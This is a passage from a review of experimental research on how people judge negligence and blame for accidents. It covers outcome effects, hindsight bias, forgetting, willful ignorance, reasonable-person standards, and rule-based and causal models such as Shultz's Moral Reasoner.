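Perceived negligence predicted every rating in both experiments. The outcome had a substantial effect of its own only on punishment in Experiment 2, where one ending was harmless. Participants in Experiment 1 may have punished Garmess for both outcomes because killing a burglar is still killing someone. Participants in Experiment 2 followed the conjunction rule, as did those who judged Cynthia.

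The mediation results agree. In Experiment 1, killing the boyfriend added 2.00 points of punishment, of which 1.66 was mediated by perceived negligence. In Experiment 2, each extra point of severity added 0.44 points of punishment, and more than half of this (0.24) was a direct effect. Each extra point of severity also added 0.35 points of blame, of which 0.17 was mediated by perceived negligence, 0.10 by how much Garmess seemed to have caused the outcome, and only 0.07 was direct.

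In Experiment 1, among participants who rated Garmess equally negligent, those who read that he killed the innocent boyfriend blamed him less than those who read that he killed a burglar (the −0.81 for blame). This is likely because some participants rate both negligence and blame harshly. Someone who gives Garmess a 7 for negligence after he kills the burglar is probably a harsh rater, while many milder people would give him a 7 after he kills the boyfriend. Comparing participants with equal negligence ratings therefore compares harsh people who read about the burglar with milder people who read about the boyfriend, which makes the boyfriend's death look less blameworthy than participants found it.

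If so, the same distortion could hide a real direct effect in the other mediation analyses, including those for Cynthia. The near-zero direct effects on blame would then be weaker evidence that people ignore the outcome itself.

When Garmess was unarmed, the outcome had no significant effect on any rating, which Nobes and colleagues take as evidence against Alicke's side. But only about 80 people read those versions, and not all the differences were negligible (partial eta squared was .04 for wrongness). An effect as small as the one Mazzocco and colleagues reported could easily have gone undetected. The endings in Experiment 2 also differed both in whether anyone died and in whether the intruder was innocent.

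### Judging one case or comparing two

In all these experiments, each participant read only one ending. Kneer and Machery wanted to know whether people would still distinguish between lucky and unlucky agents after seeing both endings. In one of their stories, Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing by a full bath while she answers the phone. She returns five minutes later and finds him drowned. Beth does the same but finds her son where she left him.

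Cohen's d measures the size of a difference by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Among 196 people who each read about only one mother, the drowning raised ratings of wrongness by d = 0.44, blame by 0.39 and punishment by 0.79. Of another 95 people who read about both mothers, 89% rated the mothers' actions equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them equal punishment.

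A second story produced similar results. A toymaker uses paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, without testing it. In one version the paint is safe, and in the other three children die of lead poisoning. Of 320 people who read both versions, 89% gave them equal ratings for wrongness, 83% for blame and 55% for punishment. Asked about the general principle, 83% agreed that two people who differ only in luck are equally blameworthy, and 64% agreed that they deserve equal punishment.

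Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle of moral luck does not arise for blame, because most people who compare the two agents do not share the intuition that creates it. But the side-by-side design makes the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious, and participants may want to look consistent. In the bath study, they also always read about and rated Anna first, so a harsh rating for her could have carried over to Beth. Neither problem explains why so many of the same people punished the mothers differently.

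Outside the laboratory, people usually see only one outcome. To find out what drives the harsher judgments in such cases, Kneer and Machery asked each of 566 people about only one mother. Participants who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he was safe. They also agreed more strongly that the mother *should* have believed an accident was likely, but were no more inclined to say that she *did* believe it or knew it.

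### Changing the perceived risk

Kneer and Machery proposed that a bad outcome makes people think it was more probable, so they see the person who caused it as more negligent and blame them more. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) tested this in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. Five used a story about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she believes there will be no flood, and spends the money for flood protection on the workers' kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. The other five repeated the designs with a driver who tests his car by speeding through an intersection on a normally deserted highway.

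Participants judged how likely a flood objectively was and how far Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe that none would come. Most of the outcome's effect on blame passed through judgments of her reasons and then through perceived negligence. About two thirds of its effect on punishment was direct, and the rest passed through judgments of objective probability and negligence.

Kneer and Skoczeń then tried to weaken the first link in the chain. They used three methods:

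- **Estimating first.** Participants judged the probability before they learned the ending, and again afterwards.
- **Considering another ending.** Participants read a harmless ending and a harmful one, and learned which had actually happened.
- **Expert testimony.** Participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The table compares the outcome effect, in Cohen's d, across these designs. "Both cases" means participants judged a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side.

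| Design | Flood: blame | Flood: punishment | Intersection: blame | Intersection: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case, no help | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Both cases | 0.49 | 0.63 | below 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Estimating first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Considering another ending | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Expert testimony | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń pooled the two stories, considering another ending and hearing an expert both significantly reduced the outcome's effect on judgments of probability, negligence, blame and punishment. Estimating the probability first helped much less, and did not significantly reduce the effect on negligence or blame. A juror who remembers judging a flood unlikely beforehand may still revise that opinion after reading that one happened.

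Expert testimony is the most informative case because it fixes the perceived risk directly. With it, participants in the flood story gave nearly the same objective probability whichever ending they read (d = 0.10), and the difference in perceived negligence was no longer significant. Blame still differed, with an effect of about 0.4 in both stories. Small remaining differences in perceived negligence may explain part of this effect, but it suggests that some people do blame an agent for the outcome itself. The outcome's influence on perceived probability, and through that on perceived negligence, accounts for much of its effect on blame but probably not all of it.

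The outcome clearly affected judgments of punishment in every design. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that ordinary people think a worse outcome deserves more punishment, although seeing only one ending makes them exaggerate the difference. Punishment also has practical purposes, such as deterring others, which might explain why it depends so much on harm. Nobes and colleagues speculate that a retributive impulse that responds to harm may have evolved because punishing harm discourages people from causing it again.

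### Professional judges

Courts are supposed to judge negligence by what a defendant could have foreseen at the time. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave a criminal case to 84 German judges in 2016. The judges were 31 years old on average and had one to eight years of trial experience. Only some of them learned what harm had followed.

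Judges who knew the outcome found it significantly more foreseeable than judges who did not, and were more likely to find the defendant negligent as a result. In German law, criminal negligence requires a breach of the duty of care and foreseeable harm, so overestimating foreseeability can directly change a verdict. The effect appeared when the judges considered the specific harm that had occurred, but not when they considered whether any harm was foreseeable. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that the vaguer question meant different things to the two groups, since only the judges who knew the outcome had a particular harm in mind.

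The participants were young judges at training courses, who may not represent the profession. Still, the experiment shows that legal training does not reliably protect judges against hindsight, even when the law requires them to ignore it.

### Does perceived negligence come before blame?

According to Alicke's theory, people instead blame the agent first, then call the agent negligent to justify the blame. Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions and mediation analyses cannot rule this out, because participants rated both blame and negligence after reading how the story ended.

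Their main reply is that they also varied negligence in the stories. Participants cannot have invented the fact that Cynthia forgot about the children, or that Garmess picked up a gun. These facts strongly affected blame, so people respond to how careful an agent was. This refutes any theory that perceived negligence is only an excuse for blaming.

Varying how much a driver drank shows that her actual level of care affects blame, but it doesn't settle whether people blame her more after a child's death because they then see her as more careless. Alicke can agree that a drunk driver gets more blame than a sober one and still say that, of two equally drunk drivers, the one who hits a child seems more careless because people are already angry with her.

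Nobes and Martin add that if negligence ratings were rationalisations, the outcome should strongly predict them. In the Cynthia case, it predicted them only modestly. In the first Garmess experiment, however, the outcome affected perceived negligence far more than the weapon did, so the same argument would support Alicke there. Nobes and colleagues also compared statistical models in which people judge negligence before blame with models in which they judge blame first, and report that the data fit the negligence-first models better. These comparisons rely on correlations between ratings given at about the same time, and can favour whichever rating participants gave more precisely.

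The expert testimony in the flood story is better evidence, because it changes an early step in the proposed chain and blame changes with it. But Alicke could reply that his theory implies people are least free to distort evidence when it is clear, and that an expert's figure of 5% makes it hard to insist the danger was obvious. Kneer and Skoczeń also always asked about probability first, then awareness of risk, then blame, so participants who had just said a flood was unlikely may have felt obliged to be lenient.

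Asking for blame first would remove that pressure. In Study 2 of their leaf-pile experiments, Nobes and Martin randomised the order of the judgment questions, and blame still depended mainly on negligence. Asking about punishment first, as they had in Study 1, therefore does not fully explain the result, but people may not form their judgments in the order they report them. The influence could also run both ways. Someone might decide that Cynthia was careless, become angry, and then see her as even more careless.

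### Hindsight bias or reasonable inference?

Even if people infer carelessness before they blame, they might be wrong to infer it from a bad outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń think this inference is mostly hindsight bias. They argue that people who saw two cases together that differed only in outcome would rate the probabilities differently if they believed the outcome should matter. In the flood story, about 80% rated the probabilities the same or within five points out of 100. On this argument, people who let the outcome affect their rating when they see only one case break a standard they accept.

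Nobes and colleagues reply that an outcome can be real evidence about what precautions were needed. Someone who reads that Garmess killed the boyfriend realises that Garmess should have considered whether the intruder was innocent, and perhaps shouted a warning, while someone who reads that he killed a burglar never has reason to think of this. This also explains why the outcome effect shrinks when people see both endings, since everyone then has the same information. The side-by-side results therefore do not distinguish between the two views.

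Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how an inference from harm to carelessness can be reasonable. The numbers here are invented. The original story does not say how Cynthia drove, so suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that she drove in fast without looking and a 70% chance that she slowed down and looked. Suppose also that a fast driver would hit a child 5% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. If she hits a child, the probability that she was careless is

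(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.015 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 0.68

If she hits no one, it is

(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.285 ÷ 0.978 ≈ 0.29

The deaths raise the probability that the driver was careless from 30% to 68%, while a harmless ending barely lowers it, because most careless driving also ends harmlessly. Someone who updates their estimate this way should rate the unlucky driver as considerably more negligent, even without anger or biased reasoning.

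The argument applies only when the reader is unsure how careful the person was. If the story states that Cynthia slowed down and looked, the chance that she drove in without looking is zero both before and after the reader learns the outcome. The results with an unarmed Garmess fit this, because the story left little doubt that he had acted mildly and the outcome did not significantly change perceived negligence. The leaf-pile results fit less well, because in Study 1 the deaths raised perceived negligence to a similar extent whether or not the story described Cynthia's care. However, even the detailed versions omit her speed, so readers still had something to infer about how careful she was.

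The size of the shift in perceived probability does not show that readers are biased either. Suppose a reader's initial estimate of a risk carries as much weight as *n* past observations. In a standard Bayesian model, the reader's estimate will be 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) higher after one accident than after one safe outcome. With *n* = 8, the difference is 11 percentage points, close to the gap between 59% and 47% in the bath study. A reader with only a vague idea of how often toddlers climb into baths could reasonably move that far, but a paediatrician with thousands of cases to draw on could not.

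But evidence about how great a risk was is not necessarily evidence of negligence. Kneer and Machery distinguish the probability of harm given what was knowable when the agent acted from its probability given the outcome as well. Law and most ethical theories define negligence by what was knowable at the time. Learning that a child drowned may rationally convince an observer that the bath was more dangerous than it seemed, but Anna was negligent only if signs of that danger were available to her before she left the room.

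The flood story is a good test of this distinction because the harmful ending includes the statement that nobody saw the downpour coming. Participants still concluded that Ms. Russel had worse reasons for her belief, with an effect of 0.78. That conclusion is harder to justify than the one a reader might reasonably draw, that the river was more dangerous than it had seemed. It looks more like hindsight bias than a sound inference about what she could have known.

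Studies seem to conflict on whether thinking harder makes people rely more or less on outcomes. Oeberst and Goeckenjan describe hindsight bias as coming from effortful reasoning about causes and disappearing when people lack the mental resources for it. Nobes and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Martin, Buon and Cushman in which people relied more on outcomes when they had a second mental task. Both findings could hold if there are two outcome effects, one from working out why the harm happened and another from reacting to the harm. In that case, giving people more time to think might weaken the reaction but leave the hindsight bias in place, unless they also considered how the same conduct could have ended differently.

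## What do ordinary people count as negligent or foreseeable?

How much people blame someone for an accident depends largely on how negligent they think she was. To predict how negligent people will think someone was in a new case, a model has to start from the facts of that case. Some researchers have varied facts such as what the agent knew, how carefully she acted, whether she forgot about the danger and whether she avoided finding out about it. Others have asked participants to rate foreseeability, control and causation directly, and the two methods sometimes produce different results.

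### Care and knowledge

Margoni and Surian wrote a story about Helen, a waitress in a mountain lodge who accidentally steps on a cradle under a table and hits the baby inside. Each of 48 students at the University of Trento read one version in which Helen moves among the tables carefully and one in which she moves carelessly. Half of the students read that Helen knew the baby was there, and the other half read that she did not. The table shows their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

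| Version | Wrongness | Punishment | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew, careful | 2.21 | 2.50 | 3.58 |
| Knew, careless | 3.88 | 4.08 | 5.46 |
| Did not know, careful | 1.42 | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Did not know, careless | 2.08 | 1.75 | 3.00 |

Carelessness raised every rating more when Helen knew about the baby. It raised wrongness ratings by 1.67 points if she knew and 0.66 if she did not. It raised punishment ratings by 1.58 points if she knew and by only 0.12, which could easily be chance, if she did not. A rule that adds a fixed amount for carelessness, whatever the agent knew, would fit these ratings badly.

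Students also gave the careful Helen who knew about the baby slightly higher ratings than the careless Helen who did not. They may have expected more than ordinary care from her, because someone who knows there is a baby under a table can stay well away from the table. If so, people hold someone who knows about a risk to a higher standard.

The experiment is better evidence about knowledge than about foreseeability because, as Margoni and Surian acknowledge, they varied what Helen knew, not what she should have known. A careless waitress who knows about the baby is arguably reckless, while one who doesn't know is negligent only if she should have looked under the table, and nothing in the story indicates whether she should have. "Carefully" is also vague, and some readers may have taken it to mean that Helen had thought about possible dangers as well as watched her step.

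In Margoni and Surian's second study, the effect of care was reversed, and 30 adults judged careful actions more harshly than careless ones. In one story, Jack's boss hands him his wages along with those of a colleague who is off sick. Jack wrongly believes that all the money is his, and takes it either carefully or absentmindedly. In the other story, James takes the last free seat on a bus, which leaves an old man standing. He either makes sure to get there first or does not hurry. Neither story mentions whether the harm was foreseeable. Participants gave the careful versions an average of 5.57 for wrongness and 4.58 for punishment, compared with 4.37 and 3.40 for the careless ones.

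Margoni and Surian suggest that participants used the man's level of care to infer whether he meant harm or had some idea it might happen. They did not ask participants about this directly, and an indirect test did not support it. Judgments of wrongness usually depend more on intentions than judgments of punishment do, so suspicion of bad intentions should have raised wrongness ratings more than punishment ratings, but both rose by about the same amount.

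A simpler explanation is that "careful" means something different in these stories. Helen is careful not to hurt anyone, whereas James is careful to get a seat. James takes no precautions to protect the old man, so the study does not show that due care can count against someone. It shows instead that a model needs to represent what the agent was being careful about, since a program that looked for words like "carefully" would treat Helen and James alike.

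### Foreseeability and causation

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) gave participants stories in which a series of events leads to a bad outcome. Participants rated an action as more blameworthy, and as more of a cause, when its consequences were highly foreseeable. Foreseeability does not change what an action physically brings about, so ratings of causation seem to include some judgment of fault. Lagnado and Channon consider their results more consistent with Alicke's culpable control model than with Shaver's theory, in which people decide what caused an outcome before they consider blame.

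*Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009) reports results that seem to conflict with this. In the study, 80 students read about Mr. J, who takes an unusual route home to enjoy the view and brakes hard at a yellow light that he could have driven through. When he sets off again, a truck driven by Mr. S, a drunk teenager, speeds into the intersection and seriously injures him. On scales from 0 to 8, students rated how far each man's driving caused the accident, was controllable, and predicted future accidents, and how much he was to blame.

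The students gave Mr. S an average blame rating of 6.55 and Mr. J 3.38. Mandel then tested which of the other ratings predicted how much blame each student assigned. Students who saw Mr. S's driving as more of a cause blamed him more. Ratings of controllability and predictability did not help to predict blame for either man, alone or in combination with causation. This fits poorly with theories in which people blame someone for harm that he caused, could control and could have foreseen.

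Mandel's design explains much of the conflict. Every student read the same story, so he was measuring differences of opinion about one crash, whereas Lagnado and Channon changed the facts and measured how ratings changed. A fact can strongly affect blame without explaining any of the disagreement among people who have all read it. For example, every student knew that Mr. S was drunk and speeding, which presumably helps explain why they blamed him so much more than Mr. J.

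The question about predictability was also an odd measure of foreseeability. Mandel asked whether Mr. S's reckless driving predicted "whether he'll be in a car accident in the future", which is a question about what sort of driver he is. Someone could expect Mr. S to learn his lesson and still think he should have foreseen this crash.

Controlling for causation may also have hidden some of the effect of foreseeability. In Mr. J's case, students who rated the outcome as more predictable blamed him more (a correlation of .32), but predictability no longer helped predict blame once Mandel controlled for causation. If people call foreseeable actions more causal, as Lagnado and Channon found, this control removes part of foreseeability's effect on blame. This cannot explain the result for Mr. S, because predictability was unrelated to blame for him even before the control (.02). The odd question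 is the more likely reason in his case.

The two studies are therefore compatible, but Mandel's suggests that ratings of causation, like ratings of negligence, can already include some blame, so they may not be a neutral input. For example, Mandel asked how far Mr. S's "reckless driving" caused the accident.

Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, so a crash on any given trip is improbable. Mandel also proposes that people call drunk driving negligent because it makes a crash much more likely than driving sober does. If he is right, people judge negligence by how much the conduct raised the risk, rather than by how large the risk was.

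Whether people judge an accident foreseeable also depends on which harm they have in mind. Cynthia might easily have foreseen damage to her car but not the deaths of two children hiding in the leaves. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in law a defendant may be guilty if he should have foreseen the general type of harm, even if he could not have foreseen how it would come about. Judges disagree about how general the description of the harm should be. Participants who rate how foreseeable an accident was must choose a description themselves, and knowing what happened encourages them to choose a specific one.

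### Failing to think of a risk

In the negligent version of the leaf-pile story, Cynthia has forgotten that local children play in the leaves. Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue in *One thought too few* that negligence is essentially a failure of thought. They think people hold someone like Cynthia directly responsible for not thinking of the danger, and punish her even if she did not choose to be thoughtless.

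Sarin and Cushman contrast this with three explanations that treat negligence as a special case of something else. People may punish someone who forgets because of the harm (outcome bias), because forgetting suggests that she doesn't care enough about others (character), or because she made a bad decision earlier, such as not setting a reminder. They accept that each explains many cases, but argue that some cases fit none of them.

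Sarin and Cushman's *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?* briefly describes three studies as evidence against outcome bias. Participants punished negligent people whether or not any harm occurred, and they punished harmless negligence more than harm caused without negligence. In the leaf-pile experiments, however, participants were more willing to jail Cynthia when she killed the children through no fault of her own than when she was careless but hit only sticks. The deaths of two children are an extreme outcome, and jail is a severe penalty for a harmless mistake, so people may punish harmless negligence only when milder penalties are available.

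Murray, Murray and colleagues, in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, studied how character affects blame for forgetting. In their story, Randy promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake, then drives past the shop without noticing. In their second study, with 399 participants, Randy either cared a lot about the cake or hardly at all. He had also just learned by phone either that he was losing his job or that he would probably miss a promotion. Participants blamed him less if he cared about the cake, and less if he was losing his job. The phone call had a medium to large effect (partial eta squared .15), while caring had a small one (.03).

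Participants noticed how much Randy cared, rating it almost 6 out of 7 in one version and about 2 in the other. This large difference had little effect on blame, which suggests that they did not blame him mainly for not caring. But participants were always told that he forgot because he was thinking about the phone call. Without that explanation, people might rely more on signs of indifference. The effect of the phone call is also ambiguous, because participants may have blamed him less out of sympathy for a man who had just lost his job, rather than because they thought stress made it harder to remember.

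Later experiments suggest that no single explanation is enough. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) describes a 2023 preprint in which Sarin and Cushman found that people punished a negligent person less if that person had taken reasonable precautions beforehand, or had shown care for the task and the people it affected. This fits an account in which punishment depends on the failure of thought as well as on character and earlier choices.

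#### Can punishment improve memory?

*Gwinnett baby hot car death was a horrible tragedy* (2026), an opinion piece in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, argues that if forgetting is involuntary, it is unclear what punishing it could achieve. The threat of punishment may deter someone from taking a risk on purpose, but no parent decides to forget a child.

In the preprint version of their theory, Sarin and Cushman (2022) propose that punishment could reduce forgetting even though forgetting is not a choice. According to the research they draw on, what comes to mind depends on value. People tend to think of actions that have worked well, outcomes that are very good or very bad, and facts that are useful for what they are doing. Rewards and punishments change these values. For example, if a man leaves a pan of oil on the stove and his family is furious, the stove becomes more important to him.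 The next time he leaves the kitchen, he is more likely to think of it without deciding to.

In one of their three studies, participants did not consider the punishment of a harmful negligent act successful if the harm stopped but the person was still negligent. People therefore seem to want punishment to change how the person thinks or behaves, which supports Sarin and Cushman's account of its purpose. The result is weaker evidence that punishment improves memory, or that people punish negligence for that reason.

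The theory fits the case of the pan of oil better than that of the hot car. Most parents already value their child's life enormously, so on this theory the child should come to mind easily. Yet Murray and colleagues cite an average of 37 child deaths a year in the United States since 1998 caused by parents forgetting their children in hot cars. They note that the parent has typically departed from a routine and is hurrying to work. A prison sentence can hardly make the child matter more to a parent who has lost one, although it might make other parents more alert.

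#### When forgetting is an excuse

People often say "I forgot" in the hope that others will blame them less. Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Forgetting and blame*, tested whether this works in seven experiments with 6,181 participants. Participants ordinarily blamed people more for a failure if those people attributed it to forgetting, and tended to think they could and should have prevented it. Forgetting did reduce blame if the person had made an effort to remember, or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering difficult.

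These results fit the Path Model's account of obligation and capacity. In a mediation analysis, judgments of preventability accounted for the extra blame. This analysis alone is open to Alicke's blame-first objection, but the researchers also varied effort and impairment in the stories, which is stronger evidence.

These results also suggest that "failure of thought" is an incomplete definition of negligence. Suppose two people forget the same appointment, one after setting an alarm that failed and the other after making no effort to remember. Both had the same failure of thought, but Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that people would blame the second person more. *Varieties of Negligence* (2026) addresses this problem with a framework that uses how a failure of thought came about to predict how harshly people judge it. One of the framework's three dimensions is whether the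 agent lacked diligence.

### Choosing not to know

Some people do not know about a risk because they would rather not find out. Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, compared this willful ignorance with ordinary ignorance. In one of their stories, Taylor runs a company that plans to sell a new fertilizer. A recent study has found that an enzyme in it kills wildlife, and Taylor reads a report on research into the enzyme. There are four versions:

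- The report does not mention the study, so Taylor stays ignorant unintentionally.
- The report mentions the study but not its findings, and Taylor decides not to look them up.
- The report gives the findings, so Taylor knows.
- The report mentions only that the study exists, and Taylor looks up the findings.

Taylor approves the fertilizer in every version, and it harms wildlife. In the first experiment, 201 participants rated how responsible Taylor was and how likely Taylor thought the harm was, both from 0 to 10. In the second, 395 participants read in the story how likely Taylor thought the harm was, which was 100% if Taylor knew the findings and either 20% or 50% if not. The averages in the table are calculated from the estimates of the researchers' statistical models.

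| Version | Exp. 1: belief | Exp. 1: responsibility | Exp. 2: responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentionally ignorant | 2.4 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Willfully ignorant | 4.0 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Knew from the report | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| Knew by looking further | 8.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

In Experiment 1, participants rated the willfully ignorant Taylor about 1.7 points more responsible than the unintentionally ignorant one. They also thought the willfully ignorant Taylor had considered harm more likely, presumably because people who avoid a report often suspect what is in it. When the story stated Taylor's beliefs, the gap in responsibility fell to about 0.9 points, so the beliefs participants attributed to Taylor seem to explain only part of the effect.

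Participants in Experiment 2 also thought the willfully ignorant Taylor was more likely to have launched the fertilizer even with full knowledge. When Kirfel and colleagues told participants in a third experiment what Taylor would have done, the gap narrowed again. People therefore seem to treat the choice not to know as evidence of what Taylor suspected and how much Taylor would have cared about the harm.

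In Experiment 2, participants held an ignorant Taylor about equally responsible whether Taylor put the chance of harm at 20% or 50%. This is a problem for models in which blame rises steadily with the risk the agent perceived. But each participant saw only one figure, so they had nothing to compare it with. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, and "responsible" may partly mean "the cause". It would be better to test these models by asking about blame and showing each participant several probabilities.

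People also draw conclusions about character. Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023) based two experiments in *Why blame the ostrich?* on *United States v. Jewell*, in which a man transported a suitcase for drug traffickers and deliberately avoided inspecting it. According to the 2025 review by Kirfel and colleagues, participants saw willfully ignorant defendants as more antisocial than unsuspecting ones but less so than those who knew. Asked how the defendants would divide some money, participants expected the willfully ignorant to steal and the unsuspecting to share fairly.

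The same review reports that people blame willful ignorance less if the information was difficult or expensive to get. The difficulty or expense gives the person an innocent reason for not finding out, which weakens the inference that they preferred not to know. It may also affect what people think the person ought to have done. Taylor only had to look up one study, but few people would expect a company to spend ten years testing a fertilizer before selling it.

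### Careless victims

Mulvey, Gönültaş and Richardson (2020), in *Who Is to Blame?*, gave 124 children aged 3 to 12 and 97 young adults stories about accidental injuries and property damage in which either the person who caused the harm or the victim had been negligent. All age groups considered who had been negligent when they judged blame, punishment and how acceptable the act was, and older participants did so more. Because the victim was careless only when the person who caused the harm was careful, the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

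People who blame the victim do not necessarily blame the other person less. In Mandel's study, how much students blamed one driver did not predict how much they blamed the other. The more they saw Mr. S, who was drunk, as the cause, the less they blamed Mr. J, but they blamed Mr. S no less when they saw Mr. J as a cause. Mandel suggests that people treat someone else's negligence as an excuse, but not someone else's innocent contribution.

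Students still gave Mr. J an average of 3.38 out of 8, although he was the injured party and had the right of way. They also blamed him more than they considered him a cause. Mandel recognises that the materials may explain some of this. The story describes Mr. J's choices in much more detail than Mr. S's, and the questions refer to Mr. J's "indecisive driving". A careful victim can apparently attract blame just because the story draws attention to what he might have done differently.

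### What a reasonable person would do

People need a standard to say that Taylor should have looked up the study, or that Cynthia should have remembered the children. The law often uses an imaginary person as that standard. In Massachusetts, for example, conduct can count as "wanton and reckless" if an ordinary person in the same circumstances would have realised how grave the danger was. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, point out that this is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls negligence, since the defendant need not have noticed the danger.

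It is unclear whether the imaginary "reasonable person" behaves as people usually do or as they should. The legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested how laypeople understand the idea in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018). He asked some participants for the average amount of various things, some for the ideal amount and some for the reasonable amount. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two, which suggests that people consider both what is common and what is good when they judge what is reasonable.

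Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers look at their phones five times an hour on average and the ideal is zero. If people consider two looks reasonable, a driver who looks three times is more careful than average but still falls short of that standard. The standard would loosen if everyone started looking at their phones more often, even if nobody's view of the ideal changed.

In the study of Randy and the birthday cake, participants rated his mistake as fairly common, at about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. That rating hardly differed between versions of the story, although blame did. So differences in how common the mistake seemed cannot explain why people excused Randy more in some circumstances than in others. How common a lapse seems may still affect how much they blame people for forgetting in general.

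Researchers' wording can also shift the standard. In one of Mott and Solomon's five studies, mock jurors were less likely to say that someone had acted "recklessly" if their instructions also mentioned acting "negligently". The milder term seems to narrow the meaning of the harsher one. Ratings of "negligence" from different experiments may therefore not be comparable, particularly if one questionnaire separates recklessness from negligence and another, like Nobes and Martin's, counts it as negligence.

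## How can blame for an accident be written as rules or formulas?

People weigh care, knowledge and foreseeability when they assign blame. To predict how much they will blame Cynthia for driving into the leaves, a model must also specify how these factors combine. Some researchers have written this as a chain of yes-or-no rules, and others as formulas that use probabilities and costs.

### Shultz's Moral Reasoner

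*A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* (Shultz, 1990) describes the Moral Reasoner, a program written to simulate how ordinary people from about the age of five reason about harm. It makes four decisions in order: whether the accused caused the harm, whether he was morally responsible for it, whether he is to blame, and how much punishment he deserves. Someone who did not cause the harm normally gets no blame, but the program makes an exception for people who could have stopped whoever did.

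The user describes a case by filling in about twenty features, such as whether the accused was careful and how foreseeable the harm was. Under the central rule, the accused is morally responsible only if all of these are true:

- He produced the harm.
- The harm was not accidental.
- He acted voluntarily.
- The harm was a foreseeable consequence of his action.
- No unforeseen event intervened between his action and the harm.

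"Accidental" harm here excludes harm from recklessness or negligence as well as intended harm. Recklessness means acting without due care when harm is highly foreseeable, and negligence means acting without due care when harm is less foreseeable. The Model Penal Code instead separates the two by whether the person was aware of the risk. A responsible person is to blame if the harm outweighs any benefit to the victim and nothing justifies it.

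This last rule fits poorly with how ordinary people judge. Under it, Cynthia would get no blame for hitting sticks, however carelessly she drove, but participants in the leaf-pile experiments blamed a careless driver who did no damage.

One of Shultz's test cases is *Lynch v. Fisher*, from Louisiana in 1947. A negligent driver causes a collision that traps another man in his car. A witness comes to help, finds a pistol on the floor and hands it to the trapped man, who is delirious and shoots the witness. Under the program's rules, the driver was negligent and some serious harm was foreseeable, but the shooting was an unforeseen intervening event, so the driver is not to blame. The court found against the driver. Even with the same facts, the verdict could depend on whether the relevant harm is described as "an injury after a crash" or "a shooting".

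Shultz ran the program on 95 cases from a 1959 book on causation in English and American law. The program's output on blame matched the final court decision in 84% of them. It also matched the recorded decision in 97% of 58 cases that anthropologists had collected in cultures without written law. Shultz takes the second result as a sign that the rules are largely universal. But the anthropologists' cases were simple and usually concerned deliberate wrongs, such as stealing a pig, so they are weak evidence about accidents.

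The 84% is probably also too high, because Shultz used early runs on these cases to repair inconsistencies in the rules. It measures agreement with judges, not laypeople, and Shultz recommends comparing the program's intermediate steps with those of ordinary readers. The user does much of the judging before the program starts, by entering that the driver was careless.

Shultz tested which rules mattered by reversing their output one at a time, so that a rule returned "true" when it should have returned "false". For most rules, this cut agreement in the court cases to an average of 35%. Reversing a rule about the accused's state of mind left agreement at about 83%, because these rules can substitute for one another. Any one of intention, recklessness or negligence is enough to stop harm from counting as accidental. In the traditional cases, recklessness and negligence rarely came up, so no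 other rule could replace the one about intention, and reversing it cut agreement to 29%.

Reversing a rule disrupts a program more than removing it does. A program that treats everyone who caused harm as not having caused it will get most convictions wrong, but those errors don't measure how much accuracy the rule adds. The substitutions can also hide mistakes. Suppose the negligence rule wrongly returns "false" for the careless driver in *Lynch*. A backup rule then infers that he meant the harm, because he was supposedly neither reckless nor negligent and was paying attention to what he did. A test that checks only the final verdict would not detect this error.

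### Causal models and degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to predict ratings from 0 to 10. Computer scientists have proposed definitions that give a number instead, using structural causal models. These consist of variables and equations that describe how some variables depend on others. Two variables are enough for Cynthia's accident:

- D is 1 if she drives through the pile and 0 if she drives around it.
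- H is 1 if she hits a child and 0 if she does not.

If children are hiding in the pile, the equation is H = D. If the pile contains only sticks, H = 0. The contents of the pile are part of the context, which is the model's fixed background facts. To find what would have happened if Cynthia had driven around the pile, one sets D to 0, keeps the context the same and recalculates H. With children in the pile, H changes from 1 to 0, so driving through it was a cause of the accident.

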